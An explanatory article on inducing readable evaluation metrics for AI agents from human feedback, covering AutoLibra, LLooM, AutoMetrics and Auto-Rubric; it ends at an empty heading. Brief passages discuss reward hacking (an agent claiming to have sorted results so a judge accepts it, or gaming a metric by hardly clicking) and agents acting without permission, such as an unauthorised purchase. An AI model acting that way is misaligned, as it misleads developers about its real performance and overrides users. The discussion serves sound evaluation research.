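# Turning human feedback into reusable metrics for grading and training AI agents

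## Why feedback is pooled into metrics

Metric induction is a method for evaluating and improving AI agents. People watch an agent work and comment on what it did well or badly. A language model groups many of these comments and writes a scoring rule for each group, and a language model then applies the rules to the agent's later work. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest example so far, a system tested on agents that browse the web, play text games, hold conversations and work alongside people. The method is useful because automatic checks of whether an agent finished its task reveal little about how it behaved, and writing a scheme for scoring behaviour by hand takes experts a good deal of time.

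### What a success rate misses

An agent here is a language model that acts over several steps in an environment such as a website or a game. In one task from AutoLibra's web-browsing data, the agent has to search a shopping site for climbing gear and sort the results by price. It reads the page, clicks a menu, types a query, reads the next page, and so on until it stops. A trajectory is the record of everything the agent observed and did in one attempt.

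Testers usually grade such an attempt by its outcome, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the state of the environment when the attempt is over. This guide for engineers, from the company that makes the Claude models, separates the outcome from the trajectory. When an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. WebArena, a collection of browser tasks, uses programs to inspect the address and content of the final page and, where the task changes data, the site's own records. For the climbing gear, a program would check that the last page lists the right products in order of price. The task success rate is the share of tasks that pass. Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers repeat each task, and the score depends on whether they count single successes or consecutive ones.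 Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

Checks of this kind are fast, reproducible and inexpensive, but they don't show how far an agent got. A human observer wrote of the climbing-gear attempt, "The agent did the right search, but didn't sort by price." A success check records that attempt as a failure, just as it would for an agent that never found the search box. A developer can't tell from the success rate whether to work on searching or on menus. The lack of partial credit also hurts training, because an agent that fails every attempt receives only zeros, which don't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

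A passing grade can hide as much about an agent's work as a failing one. An agent that clicks a dead button a dozen times before it finds the right menu still passes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scoring schemes for language models, discusses the same problem in reasoning tasks, where a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Sometimes the test itself is flawed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test allowed for.

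In *AutoLibra* (an earlier version of the same paper), Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025) distinguish goal-oriented evaluation, which checks results, from behaviour evaluation, which grades how an agent works. Testers can apply either one at every step or only at the end. Behaviour is harder to check with a program, so someone has to read the trajectory. Human readers set the standard, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge, a language model that scores a trajectory against written criteria. According to Zhu and colleagues, this can work even when the judge is no more capable than the agent, because the agent has to choose well at each of many steps, while the judge only has to classify a finished trajectory. Anthropic cautions that judges give varying answers and need calibration against human graders.

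A judge also needs criteria, and producing them takes experts' time. Until recently, they either listed desirable behaviours based on their own ideas of what mattered or studied trajectories and classified the failures by hand.

### One comment, two uses

One of the comments Zhu and colleagues collected was "If you find that the button is disabled, don't click it again". Suppose an observer makes this comment about the climbing-gear attempt because the shop had greyed out its sort button and the agent kept clicking it.

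The developer can hand the comment straight back to the agent, which tries again and leaves the button alone. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve agents through language, reports that such a correction redirects a single episode but leaves the model unchanged for future tasks. The agent may well click a dead button again on another shop. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the agent a memory. Two systems that do this are Reflexion, which stores raw verbal feedback between attempts, and ExpeL, which extracts general lessons from pairs of successes and failures. But bad entries spread their mistakes to later attempts, and even good entries only guide the agent and don't give the developer a measurement.

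The alternative is to pool the comment with all the others. One observer complains about the disabled button, another says that the agent ignored a drop-down list of phone models, and a third praises it for using the right filter. All three comments are about whether the agent uses the right parts of a page correctly. A rule based on this can score any later attempt, including those no human has watched. AutoLibra produced a very similar rule, called *Element Interaction Accuracy*.

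In their related work section, Zhu and colleagues use this pooling to distinguish AutoLibra from earlier ways of learning from feedback, saying that it "induces metrics from feedback from all annotated instances". They add that the metrics generalise to different tasks, an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. The contrast with earlier methods is slightly too sharp, because their list includes learning from preferences, in which developers also pool large numbers of human choices to train a model that outputs a number. AutoLibra differs in that its pooled result is text, which a developer can read, dispute and rewrite.

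Pooling feedback loses detail. "Sort by price" is an exact instruction, for example, while "operate the right parts of the page" is vague. A low score on a metric that is too broad again leaves the developer guessing what went wrong, but a metric that is too narrow applies to only one shop. Much of the difficulty of metric induction is finding a level of detail between the two.

Zhu and colleagues start from comments on the premise that commenting on a trajectory is much easier than creating a metric. This is plausible, and their annotators needed less than five minutes per trajectory. However, five of the researchers, rather than ordinary users, wrote the comments for every environment except CoGym, where people work with agents and 197 trajectories came with remarks from those people.

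### What each form of feedback leaves out

In a free-form comment on the whole attempt, such as the one about sorting, the observer describes a behaviour and judges it, but does not say where in the trajectory the lapse occurred. The comment also leaves out anything the observer missed or did not bother to mention. In AutoLibra's data, a comment typically contains only one or two separate points, though the trajectory may have many steps.

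A comment attached to a passage shows which part of the agent's attempt it refers to. For example, an observer might mark the step where the agent scrolled past the sort menu and write a note beside it. Zhu and colleagues expect that such feedback would make it easier to connect comments with behaviour, but they leave it to future work. Its weakness is the opposite of a free comment's, because someone who marks single steps may never say whether the whole attempt was good.

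Other forms of feedback contain no words. A rating of two out of five scores the climbing-gear attempt but does not explain the score. Chen and colleagues object that single scores collapse many qualities into one coarse signal. A choice between two attempts also omits the reason, and it does not show how good either attempt is, since the better one may still be bad. Tayal and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who prefers one response "because it addresses the edge case". When a developer turns that judgement into a preference pair for training, the reason is lost. A success label records only whether the agent did what the user wanted, so it has the same gaps as the automatic check.

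Wordless feedback is quick to give and easy to count. It is also easy to compare, because two people who choose between the same two attempts either agree or disagree, whereas two free comments may be about different things. But anyone who wants to derive readable rules from it has to reconstruct the raters' unstated reasons.

### Thematic analysis and its automation

Social scientists have long had to summarize many individual remarks in a few general statements. Their most common tool is thematic analysis, a method for finding and reporting patterns across interviews or other texts. *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) sets out a six-phase procedure for it. The researcher first reads all the material, then attaches one or more short labels, called codes, to each passage that seems interesting. Next, the researcher groups the codes into candidate themes and checks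 them against the coded passages. The passages within a theme should fit together, and the themes should be clearly distinct from each other. Some candidates merge, others split, and others turn out to have too little supporting material. Finally, the researcher names the themes and writes the report. In practice, researchers move back and forth between phases.

A coder might label the first half of the climbing-gear comment "right query" and the second half "ignored sort menu". The second label would later go under a theme about page controls, along with "clicked disabled button".

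Two of Braun and Clarke's warnings apply to any attempt to automate this. They object to saying that themes "emerge" from data, because this hides the researcher's role in choosing them. They also deny that frequency makes a theme important. In one of Clarke's studies, of 26 television talk shows, the six key themes each appeared in between 2 and 22 shows. An automated method that selects rules by how many comments they account for tends to favor common themes. If one observer in a hundred noticed that the agent had ordered the climbing gear without permission, a frequency count would tend to drop the complaint, even though most shoppers would want it kept.

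*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) automated much of the procedure with a system called LLooM, which Zhu and colleagues name as the method closest to theirs. LLooM takes a collection of texts and returns concepts, each with an explicit test for whether a text belongs. Topic models, the older automatic tools, group texts by shared words or by closeness in a numerical representation of meaning. On a set of misogynistic posts, the topic model BERTopic returned "women, power, female", while LLooM returned "Criticism of traditional gender roles" and a question for checking whether each post fits.

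LLooM gets there in five steps:

1. *Distill*: a language model picks out quotations from each text and condenses them into a few short bullet points, much as a human coder labels passages.
2. *Cluster*: the program detaches the bullet points from their texts, pools them, and groups those with similar meanings. It does not force every point into a group.
3. *Synthesize*: a stronger language model reads each group and proposes patterns that connect some of its members. For each pattern it writes a name and a one-sentence test, and lists the best examples.
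4. *Score*: a language model applies every test to every text and answers on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which the program converts into a number between 0 and 1.
5. *Loop*: the program collects the texts that matched nothing, or that matched only concepts broad enough to fit at least half of the collection, and can run the steps again on these.

Lam and colleagues found that without the preparatory steps, a model asked for common patterns in the texts returns broad, generic ones. Across four collections, LLooM's concepts covered 93% of the texts on average, against 77.7% for BERTopic's topics, and LLooM produced about twice as many high-quality topics. The coverage figure deserves some caution, since a concept vague enough to fit every text would raise it. Lam and colleagues also acknowledge that results vary between runs and that LLooM does not verify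 its intermediate output, for instance by checking that a quotation occurs in the text.

LLooM alone would not be enough to grade an agent. It sorts texts by what they contain, without judging them, and applies its concepts to the same collection it drew them from. A metric for agents has to distinguish good behaviour from bad, and it has to be drawn from people's comments but applied to trajectories. AutoLibra links comments to trajectories by matching each point in a comment to the behaviour that prompted it. It also tests the finished metrics against what people said.

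Qualitative researchers disagree about whether a machine should do this work. In the open letter *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries, including Braun and Clarke, argue that reflexive thematic analysis, which makes the researcher's own standpoint part of the analysis, requires a human. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Binary Positions* that outright rejection prevents the method from developing, and they favour critical use of AI. The letter's objection is weaker against AutoLibra than against machine analysis of interviews, because developers can check whether a metric fits new comments. It still applies in part, because a language model still groups the remarks, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the metrics may reflect that model's biases.

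### Criteria, rubrics and the two jobs of a metric

A criterion is one rule in plain language that a response or trajectory can meet or fail, for example "the agent sorts the results as the user asked". A rubric is a set of criteria, sometimes with weights, that a judge or a person uses to score a response or trajectory. The word comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Chen and colleagues require a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking. They also distinguish rubrics by how specific their criteria are. An analytic rubric is used to score broad dimensions such as "search strategy", while an atomic one contains only yes-or-no questions.

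An induced metric is a criterion that a person or program derives from pooled feedback. It has a definition, a way of scoring and usually examples of good and bad behaviour. AutoLibra's judge, for instance, gives each trajectory +1, -1 or "not applicable" on each metric, so a metric about sorting does not count against an agent whose task involved no sorting.

A developer can use such a metric to grade agents, either to compare them or to find out what a particular agent does badly. The developer can also use it for training in a broad sense, by rewriting the agent's instructions or adjusting the model itself to raise the score. Zhu and colleagues claim both uses for AutoLibra's metrics. These metrics are appealing because the agent that searched well but forgot to sort gets credit for the search and a specific mark against the sorting.

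Using the same metric to train and grade the same agent causes problems. Before training, a high score on "sorts the results as the user asked" is evidence that the agent sorts. After training on that score, the agent may have learned to sort, or it may have learned to claim in its trajectory that it has sorted, which an inattentive judge could accept. Researchers call the second result reward hacking. A milder version of the problem involves no deception. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests produce one-sided optimisation. An agent whose only metric penalises clicks on disabled buttons, for example, can get a perfect score by hardly clicking anything. The score alone doesn't distinguish either outcome from real improvement, so the developer needs another measure to check whether the agent has become better at shopping.

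## From comments on trajectories to metrics

AutoLibra, by Zhu and colleagues, turns comments into metrics in two steps. In the first, feedback grounding, a language model splits each comment into separate points and links each point to something the agent did. In the second, behaviour clustering, a language model groups the points from all the comments and writes a metric for each group. These steps correspond to coding and theme-building in thematic analysis. The results depend heavily on what the annotators wrote and what they could see when they wrote it.

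### Collecting the comments

The 197 trajectories from CoGym, where a person and an agent work together on tasks such as planning a trip, already included comments from the users. No user works with the agent in the other environments, so five of the researchers wrote the comments. They annotated 100 trajectories from each of three environments: WebArena, WebVoyager (another collection of browser tasks), and Sotopia (where agents hold conversations in character). The agents in these three sets ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. For experiments on improving agents, the researchers used 18 trajectories per round.

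A terminal or web page shows the annotator the agent's task, then its observations and actions step by step. Everything appears as text, even for web browsing, where annotators usually look at screenshots. Zhu and colleagues wanted annotators to see the same thing as the agent, hoping this would keep their comments closer to its actual behaviour. The annotator reads the whole attempt and writes one comment on it. When several agents interact, each agent's side is a separate trajectory with its own comment.

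Annotators have to name the aspects of the behaviour they consider good or bad and avoid general verdicts such as "The agent is good at solving the task", which the later steps couldn't use. But this means the researchers have already done part of the method's work by picking out and judging individual points. CoGym's users wrote their comments for an earlier study, presumably without this guidance, so CoGym is the better test of whether the method works on what people naturally write.

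Commenting on a trajectory takes under five minutes, so one person can finish a set of 100 in a little over eight hours at most. Zhu and colleagues hold back a random fifth of the trajectories for testing, which leaves about 80 comments for inducing metrics in each researcher-annotated set. Each comment contains one or two points, so each set yields roughly 80 to 160. In a pool this small, a failure that occurs in one attempt out of a hundred may not appear.

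### Splitting comments into aspects

For the grounding step, Zhu and colleagues give GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, one trajectory together with its comment. They instruct the model to break the comment into bullet points and then, for each point, to find the part of the trajectory that it refers to. The output is a list of aspects. An aspect is a triple:

(behaviour, feedback, sign)

The behaviour is what the agent did, the feedback is what the person said about it, and the sign records whether the feedback was praise or blame. Zhu and colleagues ensure that all three parts are present by using constrained decoding, which forces a language model's output to follow a fixed format. Most trajectories yield one to five aspects.

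One CoGym user wrote that the agent was "pretty good at giving me a consistent itinerary and vacation plan", but added that "it froze on the last couple of minutes". Grounding splits this comment into two aspects:

| Behaviour | Feedback | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives | The itinerary is consistent | Positive |
| The agent stops responding near the end of the session | The agent froze | Negative |

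Zhu and colleagues spell out the first triple, and the second follows from their description. The user mentioned neither the Maldives nor the 20 days. GPT-4o took both details from the trajectory, which is why it is given the trajectory along with the comment. Without these details, it would be unclear what "consistent" was praising, and the next step would have to group remarks with no record of what the agent had done to prompt them.

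The model sometimes adds more than a location. The observer of the climbing-gear attempt wrote only that the agent "didn't sort by price". In the resulting aspect, the agent "did not use the correct drop-down for price sorting" and clicked on product categories. This is more useful to a developer than the original comment and is probably right, but the diagnosis about the drop-down menu came from the model, not the observer. If the agent had used the menu and the menu had not worked, the same aspect would have added a false diagnosis to the pool, and a human comment would have appeared to support it.

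Some comments don't refer to any particular step. Zhu and colleagues quote one such comment, "This agent has too much autonomy to decide what to do on its own". The behaviour spans the whole trajectory, and much of it is what the agent failed to do, such as asking the user before going ahead. GPT-4o still has to fill in the behaviour slot, so it must choose some actions to represent the rest.

Human experts checked the grounding on 40 random instances from each of five environments and marked each one as completely correct or not. On average, 95% passed, with 98% for WebArena and 93% for both WebVoyager and the puzzle game Baba-Is-AI. Zhu and colleagues explain that WebVoyager is hard because its trajectories are long and the agent can choose from many actions. The result is encouraging, but the experts reviewed the model's answers instead of first grounding the comments themselves. People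 accept a plausible link more easily than they notice a better one, so independent annotation might give a lower figure.

### Grouping aspects into metrics

Next, Zhu and colleagues pool the aspects from all the trajectories and prompt o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its high effort setting to sort them into N groups. For each group, the model writes a metric with a definition, a list of good behaviours and a list of bad ones. Zhu and colleagues chose both N and the model by measuring how well the resulting metrics match the comments.

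Another CoGym user praised an agent that "responds quickly to write and run the Python script". This aspect belongs in the same group as the frozen holiday planner because both are about how promptly the agent responds, even though one is praise for a programming task and the other is a complaint about travel planning. The sign determines only whether a behaviour goes on the good list or the bad list. One of the metrics that AutoLibra induced for CoGym, *Responsiveness and Efficiency*, can include both.

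Zhu and colleagues first tried K-means, a standard statistical method, for this grouping. They used an embedding model to convert each text into a point, represented by a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. K-means places a chosen number of centres among these points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The clusters mostly reflected the agents' tasks rather than their behaviour.

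To see why this might happen, suppose the pool contains four aspects: the consistent Maldives itinerary, the freeze during the Maldives planning, the Python script that the agent wrote quickly, and another Python script with a mistake in it. Most of the words in the first two are about travel, and most of the words in the other two are about code. An embedding that reflects overall meaning will therefore tend to place the aspects from each topic close together, and K-means with two groups will separate travel from programming. A developer would want the freeze grouped with the quick script, because both concern responsiveness, and the consistent itinerary grouped with the faulty script, because both concern the quality of the work. Metrics called "travel planning" and "programming" would give the developer little more than a success rate for each kind of task.

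This explanation is likely, but Zhu and colleagues report the failure in a footnote, without figures, and don't investigate its cause. They also mention only one embedding model. Embedding the person's judgement without the description of the behaviour might have worked better, since the description contains much of the task's vocabulary. A language model can follow an instruction about which kind of similarity counts, whereas K-means uses only distances. Unlike AutoLibra, LLooM uses a program to group the points by similarity of meaning.

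To avoid metrics that are too broad, Zhu and colleagues tell o3-mini to keep the groups as narrow as possible and to put only very similar behaviours together. They also tell it not to limit a group to one website or one character, which would make the metric too narrow. They say the combination gives metrics that are more concrete but still apply to different tasks, although they publish no comparison with other instructions. In the metric *Element Interaction Accuracy*, for example, the good behaviours include using a search bar to find news about Brexit and using a filter to look for audio datasets, which are different tasks that require much the same skill.

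Clustering is the most interpretive step in the procedure and the only one that no human checked directly. Zhu and colleagues considered it too time-consuming for people to group more than 400 aspects. They argue that the grouping is probably sound because human reviewers approved of the other steps and the finished metrics match the comments well. This indirect argument is reasonable, but several groupings could match the comments equally well. One might combine slow responses and wasted steps while another kept them apart, and the developer would see a different list of weaknesses.

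### A complete metric

The shortest complete example that Zhu and colleagues publish comes from Baba-Is-AI, a simplified version of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The player moves around a grid and pushes word blocks. Three blocks in a line form a rule, such as "wall is stop" or "ball is win", and the player can change the rules by pushing blocks apart or together. The agent receives a text description of the grid but isn't told in advance whether a move will have any effect, so it can walk into the same wall repeatedly.

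The metric is called *Interaction with Immovable Obstacles*. Lightly paraphrased, it reads as follows:

- *Definition*: how the agent deals with obstacles that can't move. An agent that does well recognises fixed objects and avoids them. An agent that does badly makes useless or mistaken attempts to push them, which suggests that it hasn't understood which parts of the map are static.
- *Good behaviours*: realising that fixed walls and blocks won't give way, and planning a route past them; judging correctly that an object is fixed, and so not running into it; taking static obstacles into account when choosing moves.
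- *Bad behaviours*: pushing a fixed wall or rule block repeatedly in spite of the known constraints; treating stationary obstacles as though they could move, and getting nowhere; pushing fixed objects in the wrong direction.

Over a set of trajectories, the judge's ratings on a metric give it a score of

number of +1 ratings ÷ (number of +1 ratings + number of -1 ratings).

If the judge rates 20 attempts +1, 10 attempts -1, and 10 "not applicable", the score is 20 out of 30, or 67%. When Zhu and colleagues removed the behaviour lists and kept only the definitions, the metrics matched fewer of the human comments.

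For some metrics, a program could replace the judge. A few lines of code could count how often a move in Baba-Is-AI left the agent where it was. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for web pages that checks whether the agent clicked on a valid element, but they leave writing such programs to future work.

Some of the published examples are much more specific than others. The lists for immovable obstacles would suit almost any grid game, but *Target Navigation Effectiveness*, a metric for the dungeon game MiniHack, lists a bad behaviour that clearly comes from one attempt, in which the agent keeps kicking a goblin instead of heading for the stairs. The metrics also overlap. Walking into walls is a bad behaviour under *Interaction with Immovable Obstacles* and under two other Baba-Is-AI metrics, one about adapting decisions to the situation and one about coordinating subtasks. An agent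 that walks into walls could therefore lose marks three times, and a developer who looked only at the scores might conclude that it had three separate problems.

### Adding metrics as the agent changes

A fixed set of metrics becomes less useful as an agent improves. When an agent moves at random, people mostly comment on its lack of any goal. Once it can find the goal, they begin to notice how it handles obstacles on the way. Zhu and colleagues therefore collect new comments in each round of improvement and rerun a modified version of the clustering, in which the language model receives the existing metrics along with the new aspects. The model is not allowed to change the old definitions, but it may add new behaviours to the existing lists and write new metrics if the old ones don't cover what people said.

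Zhu and colleagues compare keeping the old metric definitions to keeping unit tests in software, the small automatic checks that programmers rerun to see whether a new feature has broken an old one. If the definition of *Win Condition Recognition* changed every time the agent did, nobody could tell whether a higher score meant a better agent or an easier metric. They also considered inducing a fresh set of metrics in every round. The fresh metrics matched the comments just as well, so they kept the old definitions only for consistency.

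They ran the iterative procedure in two games and on live websites:

| Environment | Metrics from the first round | Example | Metrics added later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baba-Is-AI | 4 | *Win Condition Recognition* | 5 | *Immovable Interaction* |
| MiniHack | 6 | *Target Navigation Effectiveness* | 3 | *Giant Rats Encounter Handling* |
| Web browsing | 7 | *Navigation Accuracy* | 5 | *Wish Cart Accuracy* |

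In a newer experiment on Baba-Is-AI with a different model, the three rounds produced five metrics, another five, and then one.

Later metrics tend to be narrower. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a sign that the method is working, because a more capable agent behaves in more complex ways and calls for finer distinctions. That explains part of the trend, but the procedure itself probably contributes too. The frozen definitions already cover general behaviors, so a new metric has to be more specific. Each round also draws on only 18 trajectories, so a handful of comments about one task can be enough to create a metric. The metric about giant rats, for example, concerns a single type of MiniHack task, in which the agent has to fight its way through a corridor. It is hard to reconcile with the instruction not to tie metrics to one website or character, especially since the first round had already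 produced *Combat Engagement and Survival*.

A new metric can describe an old failure. The metric for immovable obstacles appeared only in the last round of the first Baba-Is-AI experiment, but the researchers' notes describe the agent getting stuck on immovable objects in both preceding rounds. When the researchers applied the metric to the original agent's attempts, the agent scored 64.9%, which means it had handled obstacles badly in about a third of the cases where the metric applied. This failure may have received its own metric only after larger problems stopped taking up most of the comments.

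The metrics can still change after their definitions are frozen, because the lists of behaviours keep growing. The judge uses those lists, so a longer one could change its ratings. A developer who wants to compare an agent across rounds should therefore rescore the old trajectories with the latest version of each metric. The 64.9% figure comes from this kind of backward comparison.

### What the design assumes

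Induction from text works only if the text contains what people care about. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to text-based agents, excluding those that perceive or act through other media, such as images. Even a text-based agent's transcript can leave out something that matters to a user. The person who complained that the travel planner froze had been waiting for it, but a researcher who clicks through the same trajectory at their own speed might see nothing unusual. Zhu and colleagues propose collecting feedback while people are using the agent, mainly because this would be more convenient for users, but it might also catch more complaints like this.

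Another limitation is that the annotators, apart from CoGym's users, were all experts in AI agents. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this lack of diversity and say they didn't study how annotators' experience affects the metrics. An expert is likely to notice a redundant search or a click on a disabled button, while a shopper may care more about whether the agent asked before it spent money. Each trajectory also has only one comment, so we can't tell whether a second annotator would have raised the same points, and one annotator's preoccupation could become a metric that looks like a shared standard.

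Finally, Zhu and colleagues advise caution with the metrics because the language models have biases. A bias could enter during grounding, when the model matches a remark to a behaviour, or during clustering, when it groups similar remarks. Using one model in several roles adds to the risk. In the newer Baba-Is-AI experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the game, induced the metrics and rewrote the agent's instructions. If it makes a mistake about how blocks move while playing, it may repeat that mistake when it searches a trajectory for the behaviour behind a comment. The human comments provide some protection because they don't come from the model. Zhu and colleagues compared clustering models by how well their metrics matched those comments, but they don't report whether different models sorted the same aspects into the same groups.

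## Inducing criteria from ratings, preferences, passage comments and success labels

AutoLibra needs people to write down what they noticed. Many developers have no such comments but do have star ratings, choices between two answers, notes in the margin of a document, or a list of successful attempts. Four recent methods use a language model to propose readable criteria from these records. Apart from the margin notes, these records don't include reasons, so the model has to guess at them, and the method needs a way to tell good guesses from bad ones. The four methods differ mainly in how they remove bad criteria.

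### Weighting criteria by ratings

Zhu and colleagues pooled remarks from CoGym's users, who also rated the finished travel plans from one to five. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives metrics from scores like these. It starts from a short task description and a set of outputs that people have scored. The scores can be numbers, thumbs up or down, or records of behaviour, such as whether a programmer accepted a suggested edit.

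A language model first writes 17 candidate metrics: ten single criteria, five rubrics that describe what each score means, and two longer judge prompts, one of them built around scored examples. A search program and a language model then choose the 30 most relevant candidates from these and MetricBank, a collection of 48 existing metrics from research on language processing. A regression on the human scores determines which of the 30 to keep.

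Ordinary regression would look for the combination of metrics that best fits the ratings. It becomes unreliable when there are almost as many metrics as ratings, or when several metrics measure nearly the same thing. Many combinations then fit about equally well, and accidents in the data determine which one comes out on top. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares, which asks less of the data. The program puts all the metrics on a common scale by subtracting each metric's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then finds the weights w that maximise

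cov(Xw, y)²

where X contains the metrics' scores, y contains the human ratings, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The solution is simple: each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. If the scores for "includes a call to action" correlate with the ratings at 0.4 and the scores for "follows the format" at 0.2, the first metric gets twice the weight of the second. The weighted sum of an output's scores, t = Xw, is its overall score, and the program multiplies this by a constant to predict the rating.

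The program fits weights for all the candidate metrics together, keeps the five with the largest weights, and fits those again. It then drops any metric generated by the language model that has a negative weight, because higher scores on those metrics are supposed to indicate better work. Existing metrics can keep a negative weight. For example, a measure of length helps predict conciseness because longer answers are less concise.

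Because each metric's weight depends only on its own correlation with the ratings, two metrics that measure the same thing can both be selected. In one run on sentence simplification, the final five included metrics for conciseness, readability, clarity, and suitability for a general audience, with weights between 1.63 and 1.71. These four may overlap, so their selection doesn't show that the raters wanted four separate things.

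Ryan and colleagues tested the results with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.3 means that the rankings agree on 65% of pairs. The table compares AutoMetrics with a plain judge that received the human raters' original instructions. Both used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

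| Task | Human signal | Plain judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | Score from 1 to 100 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | Edit accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel planning | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

The paper gives the largest gain, on product descriptions, as 33.4%, although these figures work out to about 40%. The improvement is uncertain because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap on every task except code completion, where both correlations are low. On travel planning, another baseline, in which a model invented and weighted three criteria without seeing any ratings, reached 0.353. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, AutoMetrics scored -0.034 on travel planning, no better than chance, while the plain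 judge scored 0.199.

Travel planning had only 37 ratings for fitting the weights. On three larger datasets, performance levelled off at about 80 ratings. With fewer than that, irrelevant metrics from the bank can match the ratings by chance, so Ryan and colleagues recommend using only generated metrics for small datasets. Few of the selected metrics came from the bank anyway. Of the 125 that AutoMetrics selected in 25 runs, 103 were generated. Most of the rest were reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences to output a single number. These can improve the predictions, but their scores come without the explanation that readable criteria were supposed to provide.

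Another experiment tested whether the metrics could replace a success check when improving an agent. Ryan and colleagues used 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and a program checks the resulting database. They ran an agent eight times on each of 25 tasks and induced metrics from the 200 trajectories. The three metrics that remained measured whether the agent followed the airline's policies, applied membership benefits correctly, and transferred customers to human staff when appropriate. They then used GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a language model reflect on past attempts, to rewrite the agent's instructions and raise its scores on these metrics.

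On the other 25 tasks, the original agent succeeded 60% of the time. The agent optimised on the metrics reached 72%, and an agent optimised directly on success reached 68%. The margins of error were 6 and 11 percentage points, so the result shows only that the metrics were about as useful as the success check. The experiment shows that readable criteria can replace the check they were derived from, but its labels came from τ-bench's success check rather than from people, so we don't know whether criteria based on 80 human ratings would do as well.

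### Explaining choices between two answers

When someone chooses between two answers to the same request, a language model can compare the answers and look for the difference that led to the choice. Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2024) compresses a set of such choices into a list of principles called a constitution. This reverses ordinary Constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and use them to train a model. Findeis and colleagues test a constitution by checking whether a model can use it to reconstruct the original choices.

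Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, object that this approach often lacks verification and produces fragmented rules. Their method, Auto-Rubric, checks the criteria from each pair of answers before pooling them. Suppose a rater prefers a short list of steps for resetting a router to a long essay on how routers work. The language model might first propose "prefer the more detailed answer". A judge applies this rule to the same two answers and picks the essay, so the check fails. The model revises the rule, perhaps to "prefer the answer the user can act on immediately", and the judge tries again. This repeats until the judge picks the list or the model has made ten revisions. More than 90% of rules pass within three to five revisions.

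The check removes rules that contradict the rater's choice, but several rules can fit the same choice. In the router example, "Prefer the shorter answer" would also pass, though it would be a bad rule for most other questions.

The next step compresses the pool. The program converts each criterion into an embedding and looks for a small set with as much variety as possible. It measures variety by the coding rate, which for a set R of criteria is

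C(R) = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

E is the matrix of embeddings, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. EᵀE contains the similarity between each pair of criteria. The determinant, det, measures a kind of volume, which is large when the embeddings point in different directions and small when they point in the same direction.

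For example, if every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80, using natural logarithms. Adding a completely unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, while adding an exact copy of the first leaves it at 0.80. If the set already contains two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of one lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because dividing by |R| penalises redundant additions. The program repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

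The coding rate removes duplicates but ignores human choices, whereas the regression in AutoMetrics can keep duplicates as long as they predict the ratings. The coding rate also ignores how many pairs led to a criterion, so a rare complaint, such as one about an unauthorised purchase, is as likely to survive as a common one. The same is true of an eccentric criterion, because the program checks each criterion only on the pair it came from before adding it to the final set.

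Xie and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of ten. The gain fell below zero at the sixth batch, and the program stopped after the seventh, having used 70 pairs. It produced about 60 criteria, organised under five headings. The researchers take this as evidence that human preferences depend on a small number of principles. That may be true, but the stopping rule only detects that new criteria resemble old ones, and a language model that tends to explain every choice in terms of clarity and accuracy would produce the same pattern.

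The finished rubric helped judges. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 74.4% to 80.9% on RewardBench2, a benchmark that tests whether a judge can identify the better answer. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on the same base model and trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues describe using 70 pairs instead of 26 million as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. However, Qwen3-8B could already judge answers fairly well, so the 70 pairs only had to improve on that ability. A Skywork model built on a different base model scored higher than both, at 86.5%. Using the rubric also takes more compute, because the judge votes several times on each comparison.

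The benefit of the individual steps varied across tests. Using Qwen3-32B, Xie and colleagues compared rules written in one attempt, rules revised without checking, and rules revised until they passed the check. On RewardBench2 the scores were 79.8%, 82.0% and 82.3%, so checking added very little to revision. On RM-Bench they were 86.1%, 85.8% and 88.1%, so only the checked rules improved on those written in one attempt. Selecting criteria by coding rate beat selecting them at random by 3.2 and 1.3 points. Averaged over four benchmarks, Auto-Rubric scored 84.6% to Inverse Constitutional AI's 84.5% with the smaller Qwen model, and led by 2.7 points with the larger one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge any written principles, however they were derived.

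### Predicting a reviewer's comments

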